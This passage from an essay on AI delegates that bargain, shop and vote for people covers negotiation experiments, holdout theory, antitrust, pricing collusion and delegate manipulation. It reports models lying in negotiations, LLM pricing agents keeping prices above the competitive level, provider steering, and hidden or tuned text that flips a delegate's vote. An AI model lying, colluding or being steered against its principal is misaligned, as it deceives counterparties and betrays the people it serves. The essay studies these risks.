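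The difference may be because Claude interviewed Anthropic's employees and their answers became their agents' prompts, so the employees didn't write the instructions themselves. This may have evened out differences in skill. If so, a good interview would most help the people who are worst at telling software what they want.

### People against agents

Marta may have to bargain with the landlord's delegate without one of her own. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how MBA students at the end of a negotiation course did against an AI agent. In one exercise, the students negotiated the price of a property they were selling to GPT-5. Only the price was open, and each side had a private fallback. GPT-5 got 60.3% of the surplus and the students got 39.7%. The students were always the sellers, so part of GPT-5's advantage may have come from being the buyer.

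In the other exercise, each student played either the recruiter or the candidate in negotiating a job offer with several terms. The students had just had extra coaching on this kind of negotiation, and they got 53.8% of the surplus, which was not significantly different from half. A tenant without such training would probably do worse today against the stronger models OpenAI has since released.

When several terms are open, a good negotiator can also increase the deal's combined value to both sides, for instance by trading a later start date for higher pay. In a similar job negotiation, pairs of students reached 87% of the largest possible combined value, and two copies of GPT-5 reached 96%. This is the best argument for wanting the other side to have a capable agent too.

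Part of the models' bargaining skill was lying. A model that judged the transcripts flagged lies in about 40% of Gemini 3 Pro's negotiations with other models and about 11% of Grok 4's. Lying was often more common when price was the only term being negotiated, because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly more, by around two percentage points for a typical difference in lying. If Marta's delegate invents a rival offer, it might save her a few dollars, but she will be living in the building afterwards and will have to deal with any consequences of the lie.

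### Where skill can change the price

Skill divides only the surplus, and some kinds of bargain leave very little of it.

A delegate can't bargain with shops that have posted prices, although it can still find the cheapest one. Competition also reduces the gains from bargaining. Suppose Marta needs a box of inner tubes. One supplier will sell it for $41, and another is open to offers and would go as low as $39. Marta and the second supplier have $2 to divide, so raising her share, β, from 0.4 to 0.6 saves her only 40 cents.

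The same improvement is worth $800 a month in the earlier wage example, where the surplus was $4,000. That surplus is large because Marta knows the shop's customers and its awkward old machines, and neither she nor the shop can replace the other quickly. The surplus in rent negotiations is in between. Moving is expensive for her, as an empty flat is for the landlord, but both can see what similar flats rent for.

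Legal settlements and insurance claims leave a lot of room too. Say a driver knocks Marta off her bicycle, and both she and the driver's insurer expect a court to award her $10,000. A trial would cost her $4,000 and the insurer $5,000. She will accept anything above $10,000 − $4,000 = $6,000, and the insurer will pay anything below $10,000 + $5,000 = $15,000. The surplus is the $9,000 in legal costs that they save by settling, and she gets

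$6,000 + β × $9,000.

With β at 0.4 that is $9,600, and at 0.6 it is $11,400. She can't take her claim to a competitor, as she could with the inner tubes. The insurer also knows what thousands of similar claims settled for, while this is probably her first. A delegate that only told her the usual amount might close much of the gap, even with no skill at bargaining.

A weak delegate does little harm in most of the purchases people make often. The danger is in a few large bargains, many of them with an organisation that makes the same bargain every day.

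### Whether cheap delegates catch up

Sharp and colleagues divide inequality between agents into availability, quality and quantity, and the outlook is different for each.

*Availability* is whether someone has an agent. A working agent needs tools and connections to the services it deals with, as well as a language model. Some people will refuse to use one on principle. The gap in availability is probably the easiest to close, through cheap products or agent vouchers, and closing it may matter most to people who would otherwise face a company's agent without one of their own.

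Sharp and colleagues count speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition as part of an agent's *quality*, along with intelligence. Qwen3-Max fell short as a seller in its disposition. If the benefit of extra computing levels off, as Shahidi and colleagues expect, cheap agents should come closer to expensive ones in quality.

Some evidence suggests that extra software can help weaker models catch up with stronger ones. Zhu, Cui and colleagues gave models software that tracked the state of a negotiation and planned each round. In the job negotiation, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 75% of the largest possible total to 86%, while GPT-5, already at 96%, gained one percentage point. Weaker models also rose in the rankings when models competed for shares. Software like this could come with every cheap delegate.

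Even if a weaker delegate makes no more mistakes than a stronger one, it can still bargain less well. GPT-5-mini was among the models that almost never accepted a losing deal, yet GPT-5.2 still out-bargained it. The outcome also depends on how the two delegates compare. A future cheap model may well match the Opus model that sold the broken bicycle, but by then the landlord could be paying for a stronger one.

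It is less clear whether he could keep his lead by buying more computation for the same model. Liang and Xu ran GPT-5.2 against itself at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort brought quicker agreements but didn't significantly change the split. Both sides always had the same effort, so the experiment didn't test what happens when only one side pays for more. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), which is about small models bidding in auctions, cites research showing that extra reasoning improves accuracy on many tasks but that models can overthink easy ones. Marta could learn a good deal about her prospects from an inexpensive experiment that gave one side ten times the computation of the other, with the same model on both.

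*Quantity* is how many agents someone can run at once. Project Deal and the two-sided contests gave each party a single agent, so they did not test this kind of inequality. It would mainly affect bargaining by changing each side's fallback options. If the landlord's agents contact a hundred possible tenants tonight and find one who will pay $1,530, Marta won't get the flat for the $1,470 she hoped to pay, however well her delegate argues. Her delegate can write to a hundred landlords too, if she can afford to run it that widely. That search could get her a better rent than any amount of haggling if the city has many empty flats, but if it has few, most of those landlords will have nothing to offer her.

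## Coalitions of delegates, collective bargaining and collusion

In a city with few empty flats, Marta may gain more by organising with her neighbours than by having her delegate write to a hundred landlords. To organise, the forty households in her building have to find one another, agree on a demand, stick to it and divide what they win. Delegates would greatly reduce the time and effort that some of these steps take, but the others are hard mostly for different reasons.

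### Getting forty households to refuse together

Finding allies would take almost no effort, since Marta's delegate could ask the other delegates in the building whose rent is going up. Delegates could also help with timing. Leases end on different dates, so the forty households can't all threaten to leave in the same month. Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents can start negotiating very early, for instance in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027. Delegates that started this early could spend a year or two lining up the renewal dates, unless the landlord noticed.

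Agreeing on a demand gets easier too, because forty delegates can exchange thousands of proposals overnight. But the tenants still have reasons not to contribute. Say they need a lawyer, and each household is asked to pay $100 into a fund. If they win, the landlord drops the $150 monthly increase for the whole building, which saves every household $1,800 a year, including those that didn't pay. A delegate that calculates carefully may recommend this kind of free riding sooner than a person would.

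Delegates could offer conditional pledges, in which each household pays only if at least 34 others do. Software can collect and refund them automatically, so no household loses money if too few pledge. But a household that expects 35 others to pay can still keep its $100 by not pledging.

The landlord can also tempt tenants to leave the coalition, for example by offering a rent of $1,420 to the first five who sign. If Marta thinks the coalition has an even chance of keeping the rent at $1,400, and expects to pay $1,550 otherwise, her expected rent if she stays is $1,475 a month. Signing would save her $55 a month on average, or $660 a year. To keep her in the coalition, a deposit that she loses by signing separately would have to exceed $660. Delegates can manage the deposits, but many tenants could not spare that much money, and delegates can't supply it.

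Dividing the gain is easy when the landlord drops the increase for everyone, but harder if he offers the building $20,000 to accept new terms that every household must sign. An equal share is $500, but a household that could easily move may insist on $2,000, and nobody else can tell whether it is bluffing.

### A test of the bargaining club

Krier proposes to solve this last problem with a bargaining club, in which software combines homeowners' private minimum prices into one offer to a developer. He argues that because everyone receives the same price, owners do best to state their true minimums. Exaggerating may prevent the deal, and "padding your number doesn't boost your check".

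A small example contradicts him. A developer needs three plots and would pay up to $150,000 in total. The owners' true minimums are $10,000, $20,000 and $40,000. If everyone is honest, the common price has to be $40,000 per plot to satisfy the third owner, and the developer pays $120,000. If the third owner instead claims a minimum of $49,000, the price rises to $49,000 and the developer pays $147,000. The deal still goes ahead, and the third owner is $9,000 better off.

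He may not know the developer's limit, of course. If he says 51, the total is 153 and the deal dies. But honesty would have earned him exactly his minimum, so he loses nothing when his gamble fails. Suppose he thinks the developer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 120 to 180. If he states a minimum of m, between 40 and 60, the deal succeeds with probability (180 − 3m)/60, and his expected gain is

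(m − 40) × (180 − 3m)/60.

This is largest when m = 50. He gains 5 on average but blocks the deal half the time, even though the three plots together are worth only 70 to their owners. The first owner could push up the price too, but he would put a gain of 30 at risk.

Krier's reasoning would be right if the developer needed only two of the three plots. The software could buy from the two owners who asked for the least and pay each of them 40, the amount the third asked for. Neither seller could raise his own payment by exaggerating, and one who asked for more than 40 would lose the sale. The owners would have no reason to exaggerate because they would be competing to sell. Krier, however, wants the club to find a price that every homeowner accepts, and requiring everyone's agreement removes that competition.

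The developer could also name the price and have each owner answer yes or no. Nobody can raise the price by lying, but in a large group somebody usually does have a good reason to refuse. Kominers and Weyl show how fragile this makes the method in *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements*. If each of 100 owners has a 95% chance of accepting, the chance that all of them accept is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or less than 1%. For Marta's forty households it would be about 13%.

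### Why large groups fail even when talking is free

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, prove that even a cleverer rule could not get everybody's agreement in a large group. They consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, where each person alone knows what a yes is worth to her and one person's value reveals nothing about another's. As the group grows, the probability that it approves a worthwhile project falls to zero, provided that no outsider subsidises the deal.

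For example, a hundred owners might each be equally likely to have a true minimum of 10 or 40. Their minimums will add up to about 2,500. A developer would pay 3,000 for all the plots, so the sale is almost certainly worth making. Owners who say 40 must receive at least 40. The developer would like to pay the others less, perhaps 15. But then an owner whose minimum is 10 does better by saying 40 too, since one answer among a hundred hardly affects whether the sale goes ahead. To get a truthful answer from her, the software has to pay her nearly 40 as well. The total comes to almost 4,000, which is more than the developer would pay, so the sale falls through.

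This argument holds even if agents eliminate the transaction costs of talking, calculating and signing contracts, because each owner would still have a secret minimum price and a veto. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to discover preferences that people haven't stated, for instance by noticing that a buyer keeps choosing houses near parks. A club could in principle use the minimum price that each delegate has inferred instead of the one the owner states, but few owners would want a delegate that revealed their lowest price.

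The theorem's conclusion is less pessimistic when people's values are correlated. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, considers people who live with a polluting plant and hear the same scientific news about it. Each person's report is then evidence of how much harm the others suffer, which makes exaggeration easier to discourage. He proves that large groups can reach the efficient decision under these conditions. However, in the cheapest payment scheme for his simplest version, people who report serious harm receive compensation only if everybody reports serious harm. The compensation covers their harm on average, but most of the time they would suffer the pollution and receive nothing.

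Tenants probably have an easier problem than homeowners. Marta's neighbours could all rent similar flats elsewhere, so anyone can roughly estimate what each would pay to stay. A homeowner's attachment to the house where her children grew up is much harder to check.

### Taking away the veto

Kominers and Weyl conclude that large groups need some coercion when every member's consent is essential. A union works this way, since its members vote on a contract that also covers those who voted against it.

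In *Concordance among Holdouts*, Kominers and Weyl (2010) propose a gentler form of coercion for land sales. Each owner has a share of the price fixed in advance. The owners then report what they would gain or lose from the sale, and anyone whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the harm this does to the others. If the developer offers 105 for the three plots and the owners have equal shares, each would receive 35. If the least they would accept is 10, 20 and 40, the first owner would gain 25, the second would gain 15 and the third would lose 5. The third could block the sale by claiming a loss of more than 40, but he would then owe 40 in tax, the amount his neighbours would have gained. Since blocking the sale means paying 40 to avoid a loss of 5, he lets it go ahead.

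He is still 5 worse off. If the shares had been one seventh, two sevenths and four sevenths, he would have received 60 and all three owners would have gained, so the scheme's fairness depends on how well somebody can estimate the shares. The second and third owners can also block the sale by both claiming enormous losses. Neither then pays any tax, because the other's claim would have blocked the sale anyway. Kominers and Weyl warn that rules of this kind are vulnerable to collusion, and delegates that can message one another in private would make such a plan easy to arrange.

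In *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*, DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018) ran an experiment with students to test a tax resembling Krier's fee on the prices owners claim. Four sellers each declared a price for a plot of land and paid a tax based on that price. The buyer got all four plots if the prices totaled less than the buyer's limit. Buyers completed 83.3% of the worthwhile deals under the tax, compared with 50% in ordinary bargaining. Even with the tax, 94.2% of sellers declared more than their land was worth to them.

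The tax may not explain all of the extra deals, because the buyer in that version was a computer program that always bought when it could, while human buyers in ordinary bargaining sometimes gave up. Most sellers also missed a way to avoid the tax. A seller's tax fell when her neighbours declared higher prices, so if all four had declared a very high price, nobody would have paid anything. In a typical group, each would then have kept land worth $125,000 in play money, compared with the $31,250 each would have had from declaring honestly, before any refunds. Sellers had twenty minutes to chat and a tax calculator, but only three of the thirty groups discussed the tax advantage, and only one realised that the tax could fall to zero. AI delegates would probably work this out within seconds, so the experiment may not predict their behaviour well.

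None of this is necessary when the other side has alternatives. Suppose there are ten blocks with ten owners each, and each owner has an even chance of accepting an offer. If the city wants one bus shelter site on every block, its chance of success is (1 − 0.5¹⁰)¹⁰, or 99%. If a developer wants all ten plots on any one block, his chance is 1 − (1 − 0.5¹⁰)¹⁰, or 1%. Kominers and Weyl use formulas like these to explain why holdouts ruin some projects but cause little trouble for others.

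### When a coalition is a cartel

Whether a coalition harms the people it bargains with depends partly on what its members sell. Kominers and Weyl trace this idea to an 1838 work by the French economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot. Suppose one firm makes left shoes and another makes right shoes, both at no cost, and customers buy 120 − P pairs at a price of P per pair. If the firms set prices separately, each charges 40 per shoe. A pair then costs 80, customers buy 40 pairs, and each firm earns 1,600. If the firms set a price together, they charge 60 per pair and sell 60 pairs, so customers pay less and each firm earns more, at 1,800.

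If both firms made complete pairs, competition would push the price towards zero, and an agreement to charge 60 would only take money from customers. Homeowners who form a club because their plots are useless separately are like firms that each make half of a pair. Drivers who can replace one another are like firms that both make complete pairs, so a drivers' union raises the price of driving much as a cartel would. Labour law permits this because a single worker has little bargaining power against a large company.

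In the United States, the Clayton Act of 1914 and later statutes exempt workers' collective bargaining from antitrust law, which otherwise forbids competitors to agree on prices. The exemption clearly covers employees, but it is less certain to cover independent contractors, who are legally small businesses. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC who had together refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. But in 2022 a federal appeals court applied the exemption to jockeys in Puerto Rico who were independent contractors and had together refused to race.

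Marta works for a repair shop, so she and the other mechanics are allowed to bargain together. If she went freelance and her delegate agreed with other repairers' delegates to charge at least $25 for mending a puncture, that would be price fixing. Krier imagines agents forming a coalition "in a nanosecond", but a coalition that would be illegal among people is still illegal when software forms it.

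The European Commission's 2022 guidelines are more generous. They let solo self-employed people, meaning those with no employees, bargain collectively over working conditions if they earn at least half their work income from one client, work alongside employees who do the same work, or work through a digital labour platform. The Commission also said it would not act against solo self-employed people who bargain collectively with clients above a certain size.

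American states have used another exemption, which applies when a state clearly chooses to replace competition with regulation and supervises the result. Seattle tried to give ride-hailing drivers bargaining rights on its own, but in 2018 an appeals court found that the city's scheme lacked the necessary state authority and supervision. *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing* (Fong, 2026) reports that Massachusetts voters approved bargaining rights for drivers in 2024, and that California and Illinois passed similar laws in 2025 and 2026. Campaigners say that the laws cover 70,000 drivers in Massachusetts, 800,000 in California and 100,000 in Illinois. California's law extends the exemption to drivers, their organisations and the companies, but only for negotiations and other activities that the law authorises or regulates (California Legislature, 2026). A few thousand drivers whose delegates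 agreed among themselves to refuse cheap rides could not count on that protection.

### What drivers could use delegates for

The Massachusetts rideshare drivers show how much work a coalition takes. Solis (2026), in *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks*, reports that the state certified their union in spring 2026 and that talks began in August. The members speak at least eight languages, and some of the hundred people on the bargaining committee bring interpreters. By mid-November the two sides had a tentative agreement on grievances and arbitration, but they disagreed about how the companies may shut drivers out of the app and had not yet discussed pay.

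AI agents could help with much of this by translating, explaining each draft to every member and collecting evidence. A union official told Solis that some drivers had failed the app's photo check because they had shaved or had taken the picture outside the car. If 70,000 delegates recorded such incidents, the committee could say how often they happen. California's union plans to survey drivers across the state before it bargains, according to *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* (Leathley, 2026). Delegates could make that survey cheaper and more detailed.

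But the drivers won the right to bargain through politics. In California, Uber and Lyft accepted the union law as part of a deal that also cut the insurance they had to provide. Drivers United's *AB 1340 Giveaway!* objects that the companies saved millions of dollars while drivers got no promise of higher pay. Anyone who negotiates for a large group can trade away something that some of its members care about, and a coalition of delegates would have the same problem.

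Fong asks whether these laws make the companies' business model respectable without fixing its main fault, which is that contractors have no federal minimum wage. One group of California drivers estimates that they take home about $6.20 an hour after expenses and waiting time. He contrasts this approach with British Columbia's, which was to reclassify platform workers as employees first. A thousand Uber drivers in Victoria then unionised and won a contract in April 2026. He also reports that California's council for fast-food workers and employers has not met for over a year because the governor has not appointed a chair. Even workers with good delegates gain little from bargaining rights that depend on a public body if that body stops working.

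### High prices without an agreement

Antitrust law mainly punishes agreements, but sellers can sometimes keep prices high without making one. For example, suppose two shops sell the same inner tube, which costs them $10. A hundred customers a week will pay up to $20 and buy from the cheaper shop. If both shops charge $20, each sells 50 tubes and makes a weekly profit of $500. A shop that cuts its price to $19 sells all 100 and makes $900 that week, but its rival may respond by selling at cost, which leaves both with no profit from then on. If a shop values profit δ times as much for each week it has to wait, keeping the price high is worth $500/(1 − δ), which is more than $900 whenever δ is above about 0.44. Two reasonably patient shops can therefore hold the price at $20 without communicating.

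In a market for identical goods like the inner tubes, conventional learning algorithms usually end up near the competitive price, but *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that language model agents can keep prices above it. Records of their decisions suggest that the agents often identified high prices as profitable. When sellers used agents set up in different ways, high prices became more stable in some cases and less stable in others.

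The wording of ordinary business instructions can be enough to make AI pricing agents charge more. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes two instructions that researchers use in tests of these agents. One stresses protecting long-run profit and the other encourages competition, but neither tells the agents to collude. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a similar pair on DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that one instruction led to significantly higher prices and profits than the other. The effect was weaker than in an earlier experiment with GPT-4, so it varies between models.

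Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level. Adding a new seller that set prices at random had the largest effect. Garra calls the evidence preliminary, but it suggests that agents respond more to potential losses than to warnings.

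Personal delegates could strengthen the last remedy. A new shop has trouble attracting customers who always go to the same two places, but a delegate that checks every seller would find it on the first day. In Marta's rental market, though, new flats take years to build, and until then a delegate would have no new landlords to find.

### Delegates from the same provider

Sellers can also coordinate through a shared supplier. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords, alleging that the recommendations used confidential data from competing landlords. Delegates built by one provider could create a similar problem if information about one principal influenced the advice given to another.

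In the pricing experiments, the agents served their own principals at the customers' expense. Marta might worry instead that her delegate and the landlord's, both from one provider, would settle on terms convenient for the agents. If they negotiate only the rent, choosing one figure over another can't make both principals worse off, because whatever she loses he gains. But a lease has other terms. Suppose Marta would pay $40 a month to keep her tools in the cellar, and letting her do so would cost the landlord $5. Two agents trained to reach agreement quickly might sign at $1,475 without mentioning the cellar, and the principals would miss out on a combined gain of $35 a month.

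There is some evidence against this fear, since two copies of GPT-5 came close to the best possible combined result when they negotiated a job offer. The risk may be greater inside a coalition. Habermolt's agents wrote similar opinions for different people and tended to endorse vague statements. If forty tenants' delegates behaved that way, they might quickly agree to ask for "fair rents and better maintenance" and leave out one tenant's request to have the lift repaired by March. Researchers could test this by having the same tenants send delegates from one provider and then from several, and asking the tenants which resulting demand they prefer.

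### Mediators built into the market

A marketplace could also change what kinds of agents people have reason to use. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that choosing an agent is a strategic game, because how well an agent does depends on which agents other people choose. They want a mediator, such as the platform that hosts the negotiation, to influence those choices.

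Sometimes this would be uncontroversial. In one of their examples, two parties each choose whether their agents will negotiate in ordinary language or a structured format. If both use ordinary language, the first party gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both use the structured format, these payoffs are reversed, and if the formats differ, both lose 2. A mediator can promise a bonus of 8 to anyone who chooses ordinary language when the other side doesn't. Ordinary language is then the best choice whatever the other party does, so both choose it, and the mediator never pays the bonus. The mediator could instead toss a coin and recommend the same format to both, which gives each an average of 4.

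In another example, closer to Marta's situation, each party picks an expensive agent or a cheap one, and the second party may add a tool that looks up market prices, which gives it more bargaining power. Acting separately, both pick the cheap agent, the second party adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. With expensive agents and no tool, the first party would have received 3.91 and the second 4.23. If the platform bans the tool, both still pick cheap agents, but the first party gets 4.62 and the second 3.85, which raises their total from 7.80 to 8.47.

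This is an improvement by Madmon and Tennenholtz's measure, but the first party gets the whole gain, while the second ends up slightly worse off and loses the tool that strengthened its position. If Marta is the second party, that tool tells her delegate that similar flats rent for $1,450. The numbers are invented, and the mediator could require the first party to share its gain. Without that requirement, a rule that raises the total can still weaken the tenant, and a platform that earns its fees from landlords would have little reason to object.

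## Who controls the delegate

A marketplace that earns its fees from landlords can set rules that weaken tenants. The company that built Marta's delegate could weaken her through the delegate itself, which she would find harder to notice. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call anyone with such hidden influence a "shadow principal", which could be the provider, the maker of the underlying model or an advertiser. They worry that users will believe they alone control an agent that others have shaped. Bruce Schneier, who hopes for political proxies, is among those who have warned about such "double agents".

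### Commissions and advertising

Suppose Marta asks her delegate to buy a repair stand. One shop sells it for $100, and another sells it for $103 but pays the delegate's provider a $5 commission. The delegate picks the second shop and truthfully mentions its fast delivery. Marta gets a decent stand at a plausible price and has no reason to look further.

The evidence that steering works comes from websites, not from personal delegates. *Consumer Agents* (2026), a law review article, collects studies of how presenting options differently online changes what people pay. Minor changes to eBay's search algorithm could save buyers up to 15%. Showing fees late in checkout raised spending on the ticket site StubHub by 21%. Customers choosing among one phone company's plans overpaid by 8% on average. A loyal delegate that compared final prices could prevent most of this. But a delegate also decides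 which offers its principal sees, so a provider that wanted to steer her would have more opportunity than a website does.

Stocker and Lehr expect the temptation to grow. Advertisers pay websites to reach people, but people don't see the ads when agents browse for them. Companies may then move their advertising budgets from websites to developing AI agents. The free, advertising-funded agents that Shahidi and colleagues think possible would be the most exposed to this temptation.

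Marta probably wouldn't notice, just as the people with weaker agents in Anthropic's market didn't notice their worse deals. Suppose steering makes her pay 3% too much on average, while the prices she gets vary around the fair price with a standard deviation of 20% for ordinary reasons. After n purchases, the random error in her average is 20/√n per cent. She can rule out bad luck only when 3% is about twice that error, which takes

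n = (2 × 20 / 3)² ≈ 178 purchases,

and she would have to know the fair price each time. An auditor who made 10,000 test purchases would face a random error of only 0.2% and could hardly miss the overcharge.

### What the delegate knows about its principal

The most valuable thing a delegate can learn about Marta is how much she would pay. Say a shop sells a wheel stand for $80, and she would pay up to $120. If the shop learned this, it could charge her $115. She would still buy the stand and think she had stayed within her limit, but she would be $35 worse off.

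Critics call this surveillance pricing, which means using someone's personal data to set the price they see. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission say sellers used to offer most buyers the same price, but online offers can now differ from buyer to buyer. Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, alleges in *Groundwork's President CEO Puts AI Surveillance Pricing on Trial in Senate Hearing* that travel sites such as Expedia have charged people from expensive cities more for identical hotel rooms. The group acknowledges that companies deny using surveillance pricing.

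Personal agents could make surveillance pricing easier. Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls them a "dream scenario for surveillance pricing", because they get more data, trust and access while carrying less responsibility. In December 2026 NPR reported that its interviewees had made savings with agents, but that getting the most out of an agent means giving up more privacy to technology companies with a mixed record on user data.

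These are warnings, not evidence that any provider has sold its users' price limits to shops. A loyal delegate might be the best defence, since it could keep Marta's limit private, ask for the price again from a fresh account, and compare prices with her neighbours' delegates. Both the risk and the defence depend on who decides what information leaves the delegate.

So far the law deals mainly with sellers. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), in a briefing with the Electronic Privacy Information Center, counted more than 40 state bills on surveillance and dynamic pricing in 2026. Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey passed laws, though the federation warns that much depends on their definitions and exemptions. *Trump's FTC Wants You to Call Surveillance Pricing 'Personalized Pricing'* (Novak, 2026) describes a draft policy that the FTC published in August. The agency's chairman said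 it had no authority to ban the practice in all circumstances, but that businesses might break the law if they didn't tell customers how personal data affected a price. Disclosure would help Marta a little, because she would learn that the price was personal, but she still wouldn't know what anybody else paid.

### Values set in training

A provider can also unintentionally bias a delegate, and that bias can affect an election. When language models acted as trustees for invented voters, their votes moved towards the models' own positions, and party recommendations skewed in opposite directions in Japan and Germany.

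Marta can correct what her delegate knows about her, but she can't retrain the model. Stocker and Lehr point out that individual users can adjust an off-the-shelf agent only in simple ways, such as rewording its instructions. People with the skills, data and money to customise a model can change more. This leaves the people who know least about the technology most dependent on values that somebody else chose.

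These errors are also hard to see in a single vote. If the delegate votes yes on the storm drains and gives three sensible reasons, Marta can't tell whether a different model would have voted no for three other sensible reasons. The skew becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of delegates' votes with what their principals wanted. Marta may also come to share her delegate's views if she talks to it every day for years. She would then find fewer mistakes when she checked its work, and its measured fidelity would go up.

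### Text written to sway delegates

Outsiders can influence a delegate too, because it has to read what they write. Hall reversed the advice of both his personal delegate and his imitation of ISS by adding a claim that large investors supported a proposal. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall concludes that a better system would ignore claims about who supports a proposal and examine what the proposal would make the company do.

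He reports that models often detect the kind of hidden text that fooled his personal delegate, and a campaign that used it would risk a scandal if anyone found it. Ordinary, visible wording worries him more. He imagines a California election in 2028 in which 40% of voters get some help from AI. (He and his colleagues estimate that one in five Americans already asks ChatGPT for political advice.) The backers of a housing measure test their draft on the leading models and keep the phrases that draw favorable responses, much as websites now choose words to rank higher in search results. Marta could read every word of such a measure and still not know why her delegate favored it.

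This gets worse if most delegates run on a few systems. Hall imagines three systems controlling 80% of shareholder votes. Companies and activists would then study those three systems instead of trying to persuade millions of shareholders.

The same could happen in Marta's city. Suppose 48% of the 100,000 voters would support a measure, and one system casts 27% of the votes, with the same split as everyone else. Its no votes make up 27% of 52%, or about 14% of the total. If the measure's backers found wording that turned 15% of those votes into yeses, they would gain 2.1 percentage points and win with 50.1%. They would have to change about 2,100 people's minds to gain as much by ordinary campaigning. As with the expert at the centre of a star, one mistake would affect many votes, though here nobody chose to pass a vote to anyone.

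Hall wants AI companies to warn users when small changes in wording reverse a recommendation. Marta's delegate could do this by rewriting each measure in several ways and asking her whenever its answers differed. That would take some computing and some of her time, and it would miss wording whose effect survived the rewriting. Hall also wants companies to offer models with a range of political outlooks. Wording that sways one model may not sway another, so variety would make the whole electorate harder to manipulate, even if each delegate were still as easy to sway.

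### Platforms that shut delegates out

Even a loyal delegate can't get Marta a better deal from a website that blocks it. *Consumer Agents* describes Block Party, an app the engineer Tracy Chou built after people harassed her online. It let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet. After the app became popular, Twitter ended its free access, and the start-up failed.

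The leading case on AI agents is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI start-up whose browser, Comet, includes an optional agent that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store. Perplexity chose not to have the agent identify itself, a step that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out while the case continued.

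In August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. A person or company breaks the hacking law only if they gain entry to somebody's computer. Comet runs on the shopper's own machine. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The judges therefore held that it is the shopper who enters Amazon's site, using the agent as a tool. They added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges.

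The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for example, that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery method for the customer. The judges called this harm abstract and thought it unclear how much shoppers would blame the agent, since they had chosen to use it.

The ruling is narrow and leaves open what would happen if a provider had more control over its agent. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as covering agents that run on a shopper's own machine. An agent that browses from its provider's servers might not get the same protection. The judges said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

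*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent had violated conditions the shoppers had accepted. The next day, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity, this time relying on contract law.

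The change matters to Marta because the contract is hers, so a platform that can't sue her provider for hacking may still be able to suspend her account over what her delegate did. The appeal ruling only limits which laws Amazon can use against agents and doesn't oblige Amazon to admit them.

Some of Amazon's complaints are reasonable. It objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them. A shop has good reason to want to know when software is using a customer's account. But Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, and Marta might want a delegate to do exactly that.

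She at least learns from a pop-up message that the platform has blocked her delegate. She would have no such warning if a platform let the delegate in and then showed it worse offers.

### Agent advocates and platform agents

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) divides agents by who controls them. A "platform agent" belongs to a company that runs or hopes to run a platform, and acts in that company's interests. An "agent advocate" answers only to its user. It might run on her own computer or in an encrypted private cloud, where she could see what it did and what data it collected. Most agents will fall somewhere between these extremes. Lazar is also one of the two critics who argued against AI agents as political representatives, so his support for agent advocates doesn't extend to every kind of delegation.

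Shahidi and colleagues would class Muse as a bring-your-own agent because it carries its user's instructions from shop to shop. But Meta, which sells advertising, controls it. When Amazon blocked Muse, the two platform companies were competing for the same customers, and neither was offering them an agent advocate.

Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to win by default, because the big companies already have the users, the data and the money. Convenience will also keep people from switching, since an agent that has learned from years of a person's dealings serves her much better than a new one. This will make it harder to leave than any website. Kapoor and colleagues ask for three things to change this.

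The first is public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns. An advocate that depends on a platform's model could lose access to it if the platform changed strategy. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce that risk. But Kapoor and colleagues think Meta and Google would probably use their licences to forbid agents that take revenue from their platforms, and Chinese developers must follow their government's rules. For some time, good agents will also need more computing power than most people have at home.

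They also want open standards. Shared protocols would let agents from different makers deal with one another. Credentials would record what an agent can do and which person or company is responsible for it. Clearinghouses would act as intermediaries between trading agents, check for fraud and collusion, and offer redress when something went wrong. A user could also tell her agent to deal only with agents of equal ability. This would protect Marta only if the landlord agreed to replace his stronger agent with a weaker one, and in a city with few empty flats he could refuse.

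Finally, they want regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents, and perhaps to require platforms to provide an interface for authorised ones. Rules on data portability would let people take their data to another provider. A 2018 California law requires businesses to give consumers their data in a form software can read. That could help a new delegate learn what Marta has bought, but it doesn't give the delegate access to Amazon's checkout.

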